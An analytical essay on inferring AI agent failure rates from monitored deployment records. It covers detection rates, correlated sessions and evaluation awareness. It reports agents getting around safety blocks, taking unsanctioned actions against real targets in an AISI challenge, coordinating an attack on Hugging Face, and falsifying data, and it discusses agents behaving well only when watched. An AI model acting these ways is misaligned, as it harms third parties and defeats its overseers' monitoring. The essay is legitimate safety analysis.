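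Few decisions depend on a factor of two, but $d$ can be far below 50% if the monitor reads only a sample of the sessions. If a monitor reads one session in 100 and recognises half of the incidents in them, $d$ is 0.5%. The bound is then one in 17,000 sessions, so the clean record is compatible with 600 incidents. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic runs two automated monitors over its internal traffic at various sampling rates. Claude Opus 4.6 checks every output in one category, those with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups.

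In the worst case, $d$ is zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the safety filters and the logging for about 50,000 people working for outside vendors. The arithmetic is the same for these chats as for agent sessions. An empty log from 133 million exchanges was no evidence of safety, because it would have been empty whatever people had typed. To learn anything from this exposure, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, which it later had Claude Sonnet 5 review.

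The value of $d$ also depends on the kind of incident. A customer will probably complain if a database is deleted, but may never notice that one was copied.

A developer can measure $d$ by planting known failures in the traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 10 of 20, the best estimate of $d$ is 50%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 30%. Using 30% in the formula raises the bound to one incident in a million sessions. If the monitor flagged 100 of 200, the lower limit would be 44%, so a larger test is worthwhile.

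OpenAI did something similar with a model built to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, so readers can't calculate $d$. The model also didn't always misbehave again in the replay, so a session without an alert could mean that the monitor had missed something or that there was nothing to catch.

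Another way to estimate $d$ is to run two monitors over the same sessions. Suppose monitor A finds 40 failures, monitor B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. A caught 20 of B's 30, so its $d$ is about 67%. If A's 40 failures are about 67% of the total, there were about 60 failures, including about ten that neither monitor found.

This works only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. If both overlook the same failures, the estimate of $d$ will be too high. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's testing, raises a similar objection: the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Both methods also measure $d$ only for failures that people have already thought of or found, and it is probably lower for new kinds.

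### Sessions that gave the agent no chance to fail

An agent with access only to the document it is summarising can't delete a company's files, and an agent that can delete them usually has no reason to. Only sessions in which the agent has both the access and a motive count as opportunities for a harmful act like this.

Suppose that in 2% of the 10 million sessions, the agent met an obstacle that it could have removed by changing live data without permission. That makes 200,000 opportunities for an incident. With a $d$ of 50%, the upper bound is one incident in 33,000 opportunities. If customers then give the agent more access, so that half of the next 10 million sessions contain such an opportunity, the record is compatible with as many as 150 incidents in those sessions. A developer who had calculated the bound per session would have expected at most six.

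Some tests already count failures only in runs where the agent meets an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one in which every run starts just after an automated safety check has blocked an action the agent attempted. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. When the obstacle was instead a warning or an access error in the work environment, the rates were 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Most ordinary sessions contain no such obstacle, so such failures would be much rarer per session.

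An incident in July 2026 occurred during a test that gave AI agents exceptionally many opportunities to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

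The failure rate is 8.2% if we count runs with at least one unsanctioned action, and 16 per 100 runs if we count actions. The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Neither overall figure is a deployment rate. The public can't use these models in this configuration, the challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. To convert 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use, we would need to know how often ordinary sessions resemble these runs. If one in 1,000 did, about one ordinary session in 12,000 would resemble them and include unsanctioned actions. If one in a million did,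 the rate would be about one in 12 million. The filters in public versions should lower either rate further.

This count also depended on what AISI detected. AISI had no incident on record for these runs until 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. A general security alert about unusual data traffic led its staff to review all the runs, and AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

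Small changes in the instructions can also change how likely an agent is to misbehave in a given situation. AISI later tested Astra in simulated versions of such challenges, and OpenAI's system card gives the results. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, a 30-fold difference. A long record from customers who write careful instructions would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent behaves for customers who don't.

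### One failure or 700?

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and developers often run many copies on similar tasks at once. Suppose a million sessions consist of 1,000 batches, each with 1,000 copies working under the same instructions, and a bad instruction makes every copy in its batch fail. A record without failures then amounts to only 1,000 successful trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is three batches in 1,000, so the next million sessions could contain 3,000 failures, compared with three if the sessions were independent.

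Usually the copies in a batch won't all fail together. If $m$ is the size of each batch and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions in the same batch, $N$ sessions carry roughly the weight of

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With batches of 1,000, even a correlation of 0.01 reduces a million sessions to the equivalent of about 91,000.

The correlation can change suddenly when agents communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the subsequent incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these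 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No agents were taking part in the attack on 9 July, but by the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board were involved.

This counts as one failure when estimating how often such attacks begin, because the agents ran on only a few models in a shared environment, many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and most joined an attack that others had started. With a single event, the 95% interval for the average number of attacks in such an evaluation runs from 0.03 to 5.6, which is too wide to tell us much. Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would give a falsely precise rate.

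The number 700 does matter, however, for estimating the damage, because hundreds of agents can do more damage than one. It also gives some indication of how readily agents join an attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly took part. But all 533 saw the same board, so the share that joins might be far lower on the next such board.

AISI's 19 actions were connected too. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of them in one sustained effort, and later agents used what it had left behind. The 10 runs are therefore weaker evidence than 10 independent failures would be.

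### What developers report about their own agents

In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited monitored exposure as one of several kinds of evidence against sabotage. According to METR's review of the report (2026), the evidence came from simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and external tests, and from monitoring of internal use and outside pilot use.

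Anthropic reports that internal monitoring of a later model, Claude Opus 5, found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. (A completion is one model output, and a session can contain hundreds.) The monitoring found no malicious actions, evasion of oversight or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic concluded that the attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

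If sessions averaged 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% of completions could mean that up to 1% of sessions contained an attempt. Anthropic also calls the rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs at AISI. The two figures are compatible because one counts completions and the other counts runs, and because AISI's runs offered far stronger incentives for such actions, but nobody could have predicted the 21% from the 0.01%.

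Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, are more detailed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports circumvention of restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002%. If the monitor found even one such transfer, it must have covered more than 500,000 completions. It found no overtly malicious actions, which over 500,000 completions would give an upper bound of six per million on their rate, assuming the monitor detects every such action.

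Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so earlier records left out some of that use.

OpenAI restored limited internal access to its long-running model after a pause, and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since redeployment began "several weeks ago". An automated monitor watched the sessions and alerted users, who decided whether to continue. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, so the claim has no denominator. A week before the report, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The claim may still be accurate, since it concerns the redeployed model, but a reader could easily take it to mean that all of OpenAI's agents had behaved well.

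The system card for Astra is much more precise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, using both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own monitor graded the results. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. Neither received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI took the results as one sign that Astra is better aligned, but not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

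The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. The absence of flags at the highest level is weaker evidence, because even with perfect detection it supports only an upper bound of one such action in 18,000 tasks.

The comparison is also valid only if the monitor caught the same share of both models' failures. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into the reasoning it writes before acting, and the monitor relied on that reasoning. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's failures but only 40% of Astra's, the corrected counts would be 91 and 85, and the improvement would shrink from 53% to 7%. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, makes the same point, calling fewer visible failures together with a better ability to hide them "exactly the scary combination".

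### What long records are good for

A long record without a serious incident is good evidence against frequent failures, even with poor monitoring. A failure that occurs in one session in 100,000 would occur about 100 times in 10 million sessions. A monitor with only a 5% chance of catching each failure would still have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

Records of use can also show that a prediction was wrong. OpenAI expected its tests to reveal how its long-running model would behave, but monitored use by employees revealed failures that the tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of an attempted attack on open-source software. According to the blog post on the risk report, Anthropic thought its arguments probably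 still supported "very low". One serious incident influenced the rating more than a great many uneventful sessions, which is reasonable if those sessions contained few opportunities for such an incident.

Records also reveal trends, as long as the monitoring stays the same. But an absence of disasters is a poor guide to the next model if the risk grows with each release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that by default the true risk keeps rising until something happens, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% for one release and doubles with each new one. Five releases would still have a 72% chance of passing without a disaster, compared with 95% if the risk stayed at 1%. The clean record is therefore only 1.3 times as likely if the risk is constant as if it doubles, and if it doubles, the sixth release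 has a 32% chance of disaster.

### An agent that knows when it is watched

A more fundamental objection is that an agent might behave well only when it believes someone is watching. If a dangerous agent could always tell when it was being monitored, its record in monitored sessions would be as clean as a safe agent's. The record would then not change the odds that the agent is safe, however many sessions it covered.

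One reply is that agents make mistakes about whether they are being monitored. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 sessions that it believes are unmonitored, and it mistakes 1% of monitored sessions for unmonitored ones. In 10 million monitored sessions, it would misbehave about 100 times, and a monitor that detects half of such incidents ($d$ = 50%) would almost certainly catch at least one. If the agent made this mistake in only one of every 10,000 monitored sessions, it would misbehave about once, and the record would have a 61% chance of staying clean. A long clean record is therefore evidence against deception only if a deceptive agent would sometimes mistake monitored sessions for unmonitored ones.

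Developers try to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. According to thezvi, Anthropic answered concerns about Opus 4.8's awareness of tests by citing pilot use inside the company and test environments that it believes the model could not tell from real ones. He doubts this counts as a mitigation.

OpenAI searched the models' reasoning for signs that they knew they were being evaluated. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra seemed to recognise an evaluation 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out that the models recognised evaluations without saying so. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also criticises this gap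 in Anthropic's methods.

Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence either way.

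A developer can also try to monitor all use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including by customers. If this coverage is complete, an agent that behaves well whenever it is watched will behave well all the time. This reasoning fails if the agent finds a gap in the monitoring or misbehaves in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. It also applies only to the period since the monitoring began. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* argues that the checks OpenAI already ran on customer traffic would have caught the Hugging Face attack if the company had applied them to its evaluations.

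So far, agents' failures have often been easy to see. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but only in small tests, and they wrote openly about it. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes it less likely that similar models with clean records have engaged in a lot of undetected deliberate misconduct, but it is weaker evidence about later models that write down less of their reasoning.

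Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and AISI doesn't know how much this influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the 60 failures in 499 runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated shortly before they acted outside their task.
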